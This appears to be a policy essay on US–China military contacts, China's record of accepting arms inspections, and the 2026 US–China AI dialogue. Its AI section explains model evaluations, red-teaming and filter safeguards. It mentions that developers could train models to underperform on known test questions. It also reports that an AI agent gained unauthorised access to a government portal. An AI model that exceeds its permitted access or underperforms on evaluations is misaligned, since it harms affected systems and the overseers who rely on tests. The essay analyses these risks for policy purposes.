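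Suspending military contacts did not stop the arms sales in this period. Washington announced more sales in 2010 and 2011, after the Chinese protests of 2007 and 2008. Kan points out that Presidents Bush and Obama each held back pending sales and then notified Congress of them all on one day, and that the wait may have led Beijing to expect a change of policy. The suspensions affected the US Navy most, although it was the service that most wanted to work with the PLA.

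### A suspension with little to suspend

On 29 January 2010, Obama notified Congress of five arms sales to Taiwan. The next day China threatened to postpone some military exchanges and some talks on security and arms control, sanction the American companies involved, and let the sales affect its dealings on other international problems. Three weeks later Admiral Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said he knew of no military activity that China had called off.

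When General Xu Caihou visited Washington in October 2009, he and Gates agreed that Gates, Mullen and China's chief of the general staff, Chen Bingde, would all make visits in 2010. These were the most important exchanges, and they did not have dates yet, so China could suspend them by not scheduling them.

Some contacts went ahead anyway. The aircraft carrier *Nimitz* called at Hong Kong in February, weeks after the announcement. In November 2007 China had turned away the carrier *Kitty Hawk*, whose crew had planned to meet their families there for Thanksgiving, and two minesweepers that wanted to refuel before a storm. President Bush had raised the matter with China's foreign minister. It isn't clear why China let the *Nimitz* in, but it may have decided that the anger over the earlier refusal outweighed any benefit.

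In April 2010 a Pentagon official went to Beijing to discuss American personnel missing from past wars. In May Admiral Willard of Pacific Command attended a wider government dialogue there and met a deputy chief of the general staff, though a Chinese admiral berated the Americans for numerous faults during the visit. In June a Chinese attaché spoke in uniform at a US Army command in Virginia.

The PLA meanwhile declined to attend a conference at the Naval War College, receive American officers on study tours, or host Gates in June. The arms sales to Taiwan may not have been the only reason for refusing Gates. On 20 May South Korea had announced its finding that North Korea, which China continued to support, sank the naval ship *Cheonan*, killing 46 sailors. Kan suggests that China may have used the arms sales as an excuse. The Chinese defence minister, Liang Guanglie, later said the refusal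 was due to timing.

By September the PLA wanted to resume all exchanges. Gates, Chen and Mullen each made the agreed trip in 2011, so the suspension delayed the trips by about a year at most. China had registered a protest without giving up much, but it had not changed American policy. The Americans lost some chances to talk to senior Chinese officers during a dangerous year in Korea, though given how the meeting in May went, more talks may not have helped.

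### Three channels, cancelled by name

The break of August 2022 was much more serious. After Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, China announced it was cancelling talks between theatre commanders, the yearly defence policy talks and the meetings under the 1998 maritime agreement. The commanders' talks would matter most in a confrontation near Taiwan, and the maritime meetings dealt directly with dangerous encounters. According to UA.News, China also suspended the hotline.

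China cut off these talks during the surge in risky Chinese intercepts. The surge had begun by late 2021, so the break did not start it, but it left American commanders with fewer ways to complain. China showed that it would punish a visit to Taiwan, but it also gave up regular opportunities to object to American patrols directly to the officers responsible. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined a call that Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin had requested.

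At the November 2023 summit, China agreed to restore the channels, a concession it could offer only because it had cut them. Kan had described this cycle nine years earlier: the PLA suspends contacts and then gains leverage from choosing when to "resume" them. American negotiators could hardly refuse the offer, since they wanted the talks, but making concessions to restore contacts gives China a reason to suspend them again.

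The talks between theatre commanders took another ten months to resume. In September 2024 Admiral Paparo held a video call with General Wu Yanan of the Southern Theater Command, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Chief and US Pacific Command Head Reportedly Preparing* (2026). Two months earlier, China had halted the arms control talks because of arms sales to Taiwan, but it still went ahead with the call. China presumably saw more use in talking to Paparo than in answering questions about its nuclear build-up.

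### From Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen

When Pete Hegseth became defense secretary in January 2025, the two sides disagreed about who his counterpart was. China considered it to be the defense minister, Dong Jun. The Pentagon wanted to talk to Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, according to a Russian summary, published on Mail.ru, of *Nikkei*'s reporting. Beijing also objected to Hegseth's speech in Singapore that May, in which he called the Chinese threat real and possibly "imminent".

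Hegseth ended up dealing with Dong, speaking to him by video in September 2025 and meeting him in Kuala Lumpur on 31 October, the day after Trump and Xi held a summit in South Korea. TRT World's *US vows to 'stoutly defend' interests as China signals readiness* reports that Hegseth raised American concerns about Taiwan and the South China Sea, while Dong urged him to oppose Taiwanese independence and proposed more "positive interactions" between frontline troops. Hegseth said afterwards that they had agreed to set up military channels, according to TRT World's *US, China agree to set up military-to-military channels to ease tensions*. Several such channels already existed, so the main news was that both ministers were willing to use them.

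In December 2025 the United States approved a record arms package for Taiwan, worth more than $11 billion. China had responded to similar sales between 2007 and 2011 by suspending military exchanges. This time it imposed sanctions on 20 American defence companies and ten individuals, and the PLA held exercises around Taiwan, according to Bereziuk's *The US has suspended arms sales to Taiwan*. China does not seem to have announced a general suspension of military talks.

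China instead held up a visit by Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, who wanted to go to Beijing and speak at the PLA's National Defense University. In May 2026, China indicated that it could not approve the trip until Trump decided on another arms package for Taiwan, worth $14 billion, according to a Financial Times report cited in *US plans to send high-level security delegation to China* (Gokce, 2026). Colby still had no invitation in August. Randy Schriver, the critic of the exchanges in the 1990s, said Chinese officials had told him that an earlier decision on arms sales had caused the delay, according to *China yet to invite Pentagon policy chief to Beijing* (Gökmen, 2026).

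Lower-level talks went on regardless. Hegseth accompanied Trump to Beijing that May, the first defense secretary to travel there with a president, and two weeks later the two militaries held maritime safety talks in Hawaii. China's account of those talks, reported in Anadolu's *Chinese, US militaries hold talks to ‘avoid miscalculation’* (2026), still included an objection to American "close-in reconnaissance". Dong and Hegseth did not meet at that year's defense conference in Singapore, which partly overlapped with the Hawaii talks, because Dong stayed away. It was his second absence in a row, according to Diario Las Américas' *Militares de EEUU y China se reúnen en Hawái*. Hegseth's speech there was much milder than the year before, according to CBS News' *Hegseth tones down warnings about China*, so his tone alone can't explain Dong's absence.

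In September Beijing threatened to cancel Xi's coming summit with Trump if the United States approved new arms sales to Taiwan first, according to The Straits Times' *China threatens to cancel summit if US approves new arms sales* (2026). Xi made his visit, and the $14 billion arms package was still on hold at the end of the month, according to Huizhong Wu's *A $14 billion U.S. arms deal to Taiwan is stalled* (2026).

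This may be China's most successful use of contact as leverage, but the contact it threatened to withhold was a meeting with Xi. Trump had already refused more than $400 million in military aid to Taiwan in the summer of 2025, when he wanted a trade deal and a meeting. American officials also said they paused the 2026 package because they needed the weapons for the war with Iran.

After the September summit, the two sides' usual roles partly reversed. China proposed the memorandum on preventing accidents and is keen to finish it, while Washington is divided over what it should cover. Kommersant's *SCMP*, a Russian summary of South China Morning Post reporting, adds that experts consider the existing channels adequate for handling a collision but not a nuclear crisis or a confrontation over Taiwan.

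The November maritime talks in Shanghai coincided with another meeting between Xi and Trump, in Shenzhen. By then, Washington had spent months preparing separate trips to China by Hegseth and Colby, according to The Korea Times. Neither trip had taken place by the start of December, days before Trump and Xi were due to hold their fourth meeting of the year.

### Nobody to call

Purges in the PLA's high command have interrupted contact even without a dispute over Taiwan. The American and Chinese joint staffs set up a channel in 2017. It was last used at a high level in 2023, when General Charles Brown, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, was in contact with General Liu Zhenli, according to Al Jazeera's Arabic summary of South China Morning Post reporting. In January 2026 China announced investigations of Liu and of Zhang Youxia, whom the Pentagon had wanted as Hegseth's counterpart.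 By that May it had not named a successor to Liu.

The purges can't be the whole explanation, because the joint-staff channel had been quiet for about two years before Liu's fall, but they have probably made it harder to revive. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear may be less willing to say anything unscripted to an American, but that is a guess. The maritime and crisis talks continued through 2026, perhaps because they don't depend on a particular general.

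### Which contacts have lasted

Regular talks below ministerial level have survived suspensions best. Kan lists 15 rounds of the yearly defence talks between 1997 and 2014. The only years without a round were 1999, 2001, 2003 and 2008, and in three of those four years one side had cut off contacts. Rounds took place in 2010 and 2011 despite the Chinese suspensions.

The maritime talks have been less steady. China stopped them in 2007 and again in 2022, but they resumed both times. In Shanghai in November 2026, the two sides settled the topics for a 2027 meeting, according to Global Times. Such talks are easy to keep going because they are regularly scheduled and neither side has to show the other any equipment. Cancelling them is usually a weak protest because they attract little attention, but in 2022 China made its protest stronger by announcing the cancellations publicly.

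Narrow practical cooperation has also survived, such as the search for missing American personnel in 2010 and coordination against pirates during the 2008–09 suspension.

Senior visits are much easier to disrupt. China can delay one indefinitely without refusing it, as with Jing Zhiyuan's invitation to Nebraska and Colby's request to visit Beijing. China has also found joint drills and nuclear talks easy to give up, because it can do without them for years.

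Calls during a crisis have the worst record, although they are the main reason Washington gives for wanting contact. Chinese officers did not answer the American ambassador's calls in 2001, and China declined a call from Austin in 2023. Neither failure was due to a missing telephone line. In 2001 the two militaries had not yet suspended contacts, so maintaining routine talks does not guarantee that China will answer in a crisis.

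## Where has China accepted inspectors?

China has let outsiders search one of its merchant ships, inspect its troops near the borders with Russia and Central Asia, and check its chemical plants and a few of its civilian nuclear sites. It has also signed a ban on nuclear tests that provides for on-site inspections, but the treaty has never entered into force. Inspectors had a narrow task in every case. China agreed to all of this between 1988 and 1997, when it was much weaker than it is today.

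### The search of the *Yinhe*

In July 1993 American intelligence agencies concluded that the *Yinhe*, a Chinese container ship, was taking thiodiglycol and thionyl chloride to Iran. The first is an ingredient for mustard gas and the second for nerve gas. John Tkacik, then the State Department's lead China analyst, recalled in an oral history that officials thought this was "solid gold intelligence", according to *Spy vs. Spy* (van Heijst, 2018). Singapore's customs officers found the suspect container on the ship's manifest but couldn't open it, because the containers in the hold were packed too tightly.

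The United States had no legal right to board the ship on the high seas. American warships and aircraft followed it to the Persian Gulf, where several states refused to let it dock. In early August China made the dispute public and accused Washington of "bullying". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Saudis May Inspect Chinese Cargo Due in Iran* (1993), the solution was a search in the Saudi port of Dammam under Saudi direction. Saudi Arabia was on good terms with both governments. American officials avoided calling the arrangement a deal because China held that its shipping was its own affair.

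The search began on 28 August. Accounts differ on how involved the Americans were. The Los Angeles Times' *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship* described Chinese and Saudi inspectors "backed by American experts", while Tkacik remembered a joint inspection with about 23 CIA people on the dock. They went straight to the suspect container and found toys and ballpoint pens. The inspectors then searched the other containers, more than 600 in all. The Roanoke Times reported that they found some chemicals, but apparently not the ones they were looking for.

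On 4 September the State Department admitted that the search had found neither chemical. It called the inconvenience "unfortunate" but did not apologise. China demanded a public apology and $13 million. Its officials also used the mistake to cast doubt on American claims that China had sold missile parts to Pakistan, which had led to trade sanctions.

The Los Angeles Times' *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says* reported that some American officials still believed the crew had unloaded or dumped the chemicals. Tkacik wondered whether China had set a trap or the container had missed the ship. The search couldn't settle this, because it showed only what the *Yinhe* was carrying six weeks after it left China.

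Tkacik said in 2001 that Chinese officials had been citing the *Yinhe* ever since the incident to dismiss American intelligence. According to Chinese accounts, the United States also cut off the ship's satellite navigation, and Chinese media have given this as a reason for building BeiDou, China's own navigation system. Although the inspection cleared China, Chinese officials remember the accusation rather than treating the incident as an argument for inspections. That is understandable, since the United States had held up a ship for weeks on secret evidence and paid no compensation when the evidence turned out to be wrong.

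Saudi inspectors later did find banned chemicals in cargo from China on another ship. American officials told the Los Angeles Times that there was no confrontation that time (*Banned Chemicals Found on Ship With Cargo From China*). The *Yinhe* was a Chinese ship and the quarrel over it was public, which may have mattered more to Beijing than the search itself.

### Troops within 100 kilometres of the border

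China has opened its army most to inspection by its northern and western neighbours. Talks with the Soviet Union began in November 1989. After the Soviet collapse, Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan negotiated with China as a single party. The five countries signed an agreement on confidence-building in Shanghai in April 1996 and another on force reductions in Moscow a year later. Both apply within 100 km of the border on either side.

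The ambassadors of the five countries sent the text of the first agreement to the United Nations, as Qin, Arystanbekova and colleagues (1996), in *Letter dated 13 May 1996 from the representatives of China, Kazakstan, Kyrgyzstan*. It contains these rules for the zone:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Exercises with more than 40,000 troops on the eastern Russian–Chinese border | Banned |
| Exercises with more than 4,000 troops or 50 tanks on the rest of the border | Banned |
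| Exercises with more than 25,000 troops | At most once a year, with ten days' written notice |
| Bringing in 9,000 troops or 250 tanks from outside | Ten days' written notice |
| Live firing within 15 km of the border | At most one regiment |
| New units within 10 km of the border | Border guards only |

Each side must also tell the other every year how many troops and main weapons it has in the zone. This goes well beyond the voluntary 2014 memorandum with the United States. China was therefore willing to accept binding disclosure rules, at least with these neighbours.

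The agreement requires a side to invite observers only to exercises of 35,000 troops or more, and it bans exercises above 40,000. The duty is therefore narrow on the eastern border and never applies on the rest of the border, where exercises can't exceed 4,000 troops. From 25,000 troops, invitations depend on reciprocity. The host also sets the observers' route and limits what they may see.

If one side suspects a violation, it can ask a question, and the other has seven days to answer, or two in an emergency. If it still has doubts, it can ask again or propose a meeting. It cannot insist on visiting the site, because the 1996 agreement leaves visits to the host's discretion.

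The 1997 agreement added limits on troops and weapons and a right to inspect. The Kazakh law firm Заң және Құқық provides the text as *The ratification of the agreement between the Republic of Kazakhstan*. Each side may keep up to 130,400 soldiers and airmen in the zone, along with 3,900 tanks, 4,540 artillery pieces, 290 combat aircraft and 434 combat helicopters. Of the 3,900 tanks, 3,810 are allotted to the eastern section. Border guards have a separate limit of 55,000.

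The agreement leaves out the most sensitive forces. It doesn't cover strategic missiles, long-range aircraft or the navy, according to Russian experts cited by Business Standard (1997). It also treats the areas around the Russian cities of Khabarovsk and Vladivostok as sensitive and seems to exempt them from inspection, which would shield Russian forces there from Chinese inspectors. The equal ceilings were a heavier burden for Russia, because much of its population and infrastructure in the Far East is close to the border, whereas China could station troops farther back and still reinforce the border quickly.

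Outsiders cannot easily find out how well the inspections have worked, because the agreements oblige the parties to keep the exchanged data secret, even after the 1996 agreement ends. The Jamestown Foundation's *Presidents Sign Border Agreement* (1997) noted that few details of the second agreement were public when the leaders signed it after some seven years of negotiation. None of the five governments appears to have published a regular count of inspections or their results.

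The arrangements have at least lasted. The 1997 agreement was due to run until the end of 2020 (FAS, *Mutual Reduction of Military Forces in the Border Areas*). In an April 2026 letter to the joint group that supervises both agreements, the Chinese foreign minister praised them as a successful example for other countries (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Wang Yi Sends Congratulatory Letter on the 30th Anniversary*, 2026). Experts at a 2016 symposium also credited the arrangement with keeping the borders calm (Shanghai Daily, *Experts praise role of 'Shanghai Five' in security*, 2016).

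This suggests that the governments are content with the agreements, but it is little evidence of how thorough the inspections are. China and Russia also settled their border disputes and became close partners in these years, so the border might have been quiet even without inspections.

### Chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the production, possession and use of chemical weapons. China signed it in January 1993, months before the *Yinhe* affair, and has been a member since it took effect in April 1997. Members declare the plants that make or use certain chemicals, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit some of these plants. Both chemicals that the Americans expected to find on the *Yinhe* are on the convention's lists.

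Suppose a Chinese company makes thiodiglycol for use in ink. If it makes more than a set amount, China has to declare the plant. The OPCW must give at least 48 hours' notice of an inspection, which normally lasts no more than 96 hours. Inspectors compare the plant's equipment and records with the declaration, and check that no thiodiglycol is missing and that the plant isn't making any of the most restricted chemicals. They don't need to know who buys the ink or how the company keeps its costs down.

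Plants that handle less dangerous chemicals get five days' notice of an inspection, which lasts about a day. The convention limits how many of these plants the OPCW can inspect in one country each year to three plus 5% of the declared sites, or 20, whichever is lower. A country with 340 such sites reaches the limit of 20, and one with 1,000 can receive no more. China has one of the world's largest chemical industries and is almost certainly at the limit, so its average plant is less likely to be inspected than a similar plant in a small country.

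China has hosted several hundred inspections by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) since 1997, which has made outside inspection fairly routine for part of Chinese industry. American officials have still questioned whether China declared all of its past chemical weapons work. Visits to declared plants can't settle that question, because inspectors would not see any plant that China had left undeclared.

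The convention allows challenge inspections, in which any member can ask the OPCW to inspect any site in another member's territory, including a military base. The host can't simply refuse, and the OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. No member is known to have requested a challenge inspection, so nobody knows how China would respond to one at a military base.

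A host that received such a request could protect its secrets through managed access. Staff may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers before the inspectors come in. They can restrict sample analysis to whether listed chemicals are present, so that it doesn't reveal, say, the composition of a new rocket fuel. They can also let inspectors choose only a limited number of rooms at random. If the host withholds access, it has to make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying.

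Letting inspectors choose rooms at random can deter cheating without opening a whole site. Suppose a site has 40 rooms, and two of them contain evidence of a banned weapon. Inspectors who pick 10 rooms have a 44% chance of entering at least one of the two, and inspectors who pick 20 have a 76% chance. In the second case, the host keeps half of its rooms closed but takes a large risk if it cheats, because it doesn't know which rooms the inspectors will pick. This is a practical response to Coe and Vaynman's worry about inspections that reveal too much.

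The Chemical Weapons Convention also gives China a benefit that most members don't get. It obliges Japan to pay for destroying the several hundred thousand chemical munitions its army left in China at the end of the Second World War. OPCW inspectors check this work, so China wants some of the inspections on its territory because they monitor Japan's performance.

### Nuclear sites and the test ban

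China joined the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1984 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. The treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to let the agency check all their nuclear material. It exempts China and the other four nuclear powers it recognises, but all five have made voluntary agreements with the agency. China signed its agreement in 1988.

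Under that agreement, China lists the civilian sites it is willing to open and can take sites off the list. The IAEA decides which of the listed sites to inspect. The agency has little reason to spend much money inspecting a country that may legally make nuclear weapons, so it has chosen only a handful. Its inspectors can confirm that declared material is still where it should be, but they cannot determine how many warheads China has or whether it is making more.

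Inspectors could help settle the dispute over the purpose of China's two fast-breeder reactors, but only if China offered the reactors for inspection and the International Atomic Energy Agency selected them. China's plutonium reports, which it stopped sending after 2017, were also voluntary and were separate from the inspections.

China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996 but, like the United States, has not ratified it. The treaty can't enter into force until both do, so no country has to accept an inspection under it yet. If it did enter into force, a member that suspected a secret explosion could request an inspection of an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres. At least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council would have to approve the request.

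China bargained hard over that number. A simple majority would have required only 26 votes, and China wanted a higher threshold so that a few powerful countries couldn't easily send inspectors to its test site. When it signed, it also declared that it opposed any abuse of verification, including the use of espionage to infringe its sovereignty. This seems to be a response to the *Yinhe* affair, though China had already warned against abusive inspections before the ship sailed.

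Both the test-ban treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention address that complaint sensibly. If a government makes an abusive request for an inspection, the other members can make it pay some of the cost. Under the test-ban treaty, they can also suspend its right to request more. That treaty also requires 30 governments to approve an inspection, so an American president who was as wrong about a test as Clinton was about the *Yinhe* would have to convince them first.

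Technology may also have made inspection easier to accept. Liu Gongliang, a physicist who advised China's test-ban negotiators, argued that governments join such treaties once the benefits of disclosure outweigh the burden of guarding a secret that is getting harder to keep. Foreign seismic stations could already detect most Chinese tests by the 1990s, so China gave up less secrecy than it would have 20 years earlier.

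### Which features recur?

The cases differ in whether both sides had the same obligations, whether an international body ran the inspections, how much inspectors could look at, how strong the parties were and what China gained.

| Case | Equal obligations? | Multilateral body? | Limited scope? | Comparable strength? | What China gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Yinhe* search | No | No, but a third country led | Yes, one ship | No | The ship's release and a public victory |
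| Border agreements | Yes, on paper | No, a joint group of the parties | Yes, certain forces in a 100 km zone | Roughly, in ground forces | Limits on Russian forces |
| Chemical convention | Yes | Yes | Yes for routine visits, less so for challenges | No | Limits on rivals, Japanese clean-up |
| Nuclear safeguards | No, in China's favour | Yes | Yes, sites China offers | No | Easier access to foreign nuclear technology |
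| Test ban (not in force) | Yes | Yes | Yes, one area | No | Limits on rivals' tests |

Only two features appear in all five cases, the limited scope of the inspections and some gain for China. The gain is weak evidence, because one can nearly always find a benefit after a government has agreed to something. The limited scope is more informative. China has not given any foreign inspector a general right to inspect its armed forces, and neither has any other nuclear power.

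Three of the cases involved equal obligations and three involved an international body, but neither condition seems to be enough for China to accept inspectors. In 2021 China rejected a World Health Organization plan for further research into the origins of Covid-19 that included audits of laboratories in Wuhan. An international body would have run the study, but the audits would have applied only to China and followed an American campaign of accusations. China did allow a search of the *Yinhe* under similar pressure, though the ship was stranded at sea at the time.

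Only the border agreements involved parties of comparable strength, which counts against the argument that openness always favours the stronger side. China accepted chemical inspections under the same convention as the United States, although it was much weaker. But the inspectors work for the OPCW, and China can reject individual inspectors in advance. The border agreements are also the only case in which foreign officers have a regular right to inspect the PLA itself. China may be willing to let almost anybody inspect its factories under the right rules, but let only a country that is about as strong or that it trusts inspect its troops. Its launch notices to Russia are also consistent with this.

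Five cases can't establish such a rule. Five yes-or-no features can combine in 32 ways, so several rules fit the record equally well. The cases are also mostly successes, so a proper test would need a similar list of inspections that China refused.

They also come from a single decade, when China was recovering from isolation after 1989, wanted foreign technology and trade, and had an army that worried few people outside Asia. Apart from a broader safeguards agreement that took effect in 2002, it has accepted no major new kind of arms inspection since. The argument from weakness predicts the opposite, that China would resist inspection while it was weak and accept more as it grew stronger.

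## What have the two governments agreed about AI, and what visits are proposed?

By late November 2026, the US and Chinese governments had agreed to talk about AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. They had not agreed to visit each other's AI developers or test each other's systems, and neither appears to have publicly proposed doing so. An American official said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing new models, which would be a smaller step. Foreigners can already test some Chinese models without an invitation because Chinese companies have published them.

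### What can a test or a visit reveal?

An AI evaluation tests what a model can do or how it tends to behave. A model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, which a developer produces through training. Testers might give a model 200 hacking problems and count how many it solves. They might also try to trick it into helping make a weapon, which they call red-teaming. Developers usually add safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, so the same model can score very differently with the safeguards on and off.

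Suppose American officials want to know whether an unreleased Chinese model could break into a power station's computers. If the two governments exchange testing methods, the Americans send their questions and scoring rules to Beijing, and a Chinese team runs the test. The Americans learn only what the Chinese choose to report. The questions also show the Chinese what the Americans worry about, and a dishonest company could train its model to do badly on them. Even exchanging methods can involve secrets, since a realistic question about attacking a power station may reveal a real weakness.

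A laboratory visit is a tour or a working stay at an AI developer. Visiting Americans could ask engineers how they decide whether a model is safe to release, and judge whether the engineers seemed competent. They would see measurements of the model only if the hosts showed them. The host's main risk is that visitors learn something useful from a conversation or a screen.

In a hosted evaluation, outsiders test the model on the developer's premises or equipment. They get their own results, but the developer chooses the model, sets the hours and decides whether the safeguards are on. The outsiders may be unable to tell whether the developer has a stronger model it hasn't mentioned. The developer reveals what its model can and can't do, and could lose the model's weights if its security is poor.

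The conditions a host sets for a visit can matter as much as its permission. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 attempts. Testers allowed 100 attempts have about a 10% chance of seeing it, while testers allowed 3,000 have a 95% chance. A company could therefore limit foreign evaluators to a single afternoon and truthfully announce that they had found nothing.

### From Geneva to Washington

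US and Chinese officials held the first meeting of an intergovernmental dialogue on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. China's Foreign Ministry called the exchange of views "in-depth, professional and constructive", according to Zhang (2024) in China Daily. The two sides issued separate accounts but no joint statement and agreed on no projects or rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

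In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to the aisafetychina newsletter's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, the Geneva talks led to this agreement. Like the two countries' 1998 promise not to target nuclear weapons at each other, it gave neither side a way to check the other's compliance. It also left open how far AI may influence the decision, for example by warning a president of incoming missiles.

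Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has suggested building on the nuclear statement by bringing in other nuclear powers, such as Britain, France and Russia, and working out more detailed rules for assessing and controlling the risks. He considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, so he thinks the two countries will need to agree on red lines.

The two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again for two years. During President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to restart talks. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) attributes the announcement to Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun. According to The Wire China, American media had reported three topics for the summit: unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and the misuse of open-source tools by non-state groups. US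 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent stressed the last of these, saying the talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to such groups and could begin within four to eight weeks.

The talks came about four months after the May agreement. China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI, after Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York (Roytburg 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). The ministry presumably meant the first since the May agreement, because the Geneva meeting had almost the same name.

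### Two texts, two names

Trump and Xi approved the arrangement during Xi's state visit to Washington later that week. Each government then published its own account, the White House in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and Xinhua in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both passages on AI, which are short enough to compare almost line by line.

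| | White House text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |
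| Definition of an incident | None | None |
| Tests or visits | None | None |

The Trump administration now calls AI "super intelligence". Researchers generally use the word for systems far more capable than people, so the White House text sounds more ambitious than it is. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese text uses only "AI", and the Foreign Ministry would say just that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

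The name itself matters little, but the White House announced an agreement between the leaders that China declined to confirm, much as the PLA never confirmed that General Jing would visit STRATCOM. American accounts of what Chinese leaders have accepted in private therefore warrant some caution, even when the American official is honestly reporting what he heard.

Both texts include a promise of an incident channel, and Bessent had proposed one for incidents that affect national security. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it isn't clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. The military telephone link at least has a written procedure for requesting a call.

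A recent accident suggests why the two governments might want such a channel. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that can carry out tasks on its own, gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal, according to ChinaTechNews. If the portal had been Chinese, officials in Beijing could easily have mistaken the intrusion for an American attack. Xiao Qian, another Tsinghua scholar, warned in May that governments might misread a malfunctioning AI system in this way. But a government can report such an accident only if it knows about it, and the company involved may find out first. The September texts don't mention companies in connection with the channel.

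The two governments also disagree about where the dialogue should lead. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). The day Stan's article appeared, Guo said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI (Beijing Review, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). In October, Foreign Minister Wang Yi called for the two countries to "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance*, 2026).

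These speeches may be meant for different audiences, and officials can probably still exchange notes on cyberattacks through the incident channel while disagreeing about the United Nations. The disagreement is more likely to obstruct inspections, because an international body ran the chemical and nuclear inspections that China accepted, and the Trump administration has ruled out anything that looks like an international body governing AI.

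### Bessent's speech and the meeting in Shenzhen

Bessent gave the clearest official statement about testing in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York on 10 November 2026. He said the Americans expected "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to compare ways of keeping human judgement in command of the technology.

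Testing a model before release can prevent harm, whereas an incident channel only helps after something has gone wrong. But "best practices" are methods, so China could take part without giving Americans access to an unreleased model. Bessent was also stating an expectation, and neither of the September texts had mentioned testing.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. They talked for about an hour, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. They also had to cover trade, Iran and Taiwan, so they can't have discussed AI in much detail. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, which reports Xi saying that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination against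 safety risks and ensure that AI stays under human control. It doesn't mention testing, military uses, the incident channel or the dialogue itself, so it is unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place.

The Americans described a bigger result. At the White House the next day, Trump said he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He did not say what the guardrails would be or when officials would negotiate them. Still, his tone had changed since the morning of 24 September, when he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is".

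Bessent went further in a television interview that day, saying the presidents had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also said that "no major military operation" should start unless a human is involved.

These would be very different promises. A warship's defences may fire at an incoming missile automatically because nobody on board could react in time. This would break a rule covering every military decision, but probably not one covering only major operations. Officers could satisfy either rule by having somebody approve whatever a computer recommended. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warned that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless the two sides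 define which decisions must stay with humans.

The following week VOA, the US government broadcaster, reported that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement Bessent described. Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, did issue a written declaration in Shenzhen that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Xi may well have told Trump something close to what Bessent reported, since it fits Xi's public position on human control. But nobody can say which decisions the agreement covers until China publishes a version of it.

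Wu Xinbo of Fudan University said on the day of the meeting that working teams should put the presidents' understandings into practice (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). The presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which would give them another chance to publish a text on AI.

### Who has proposed visits or joint tests?

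The official record through late November contains no proposal for laboratory visits, joint tests or months-long placements of foreign evaluators at a developer. Scholars and the head of one American company have published related ideas, but most involve sharing knowledge about models rather than giving outsiders access to them.

On the American side, Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends that the two governments share approaches to a short list of technical dangers, including cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and faults such as defective code that could badly damage infrastructure. Officials would exchange testing protocols and red-teaming techniques. This is close to what Bessent described, and a government could do most of it by sending documents and holding seminars.

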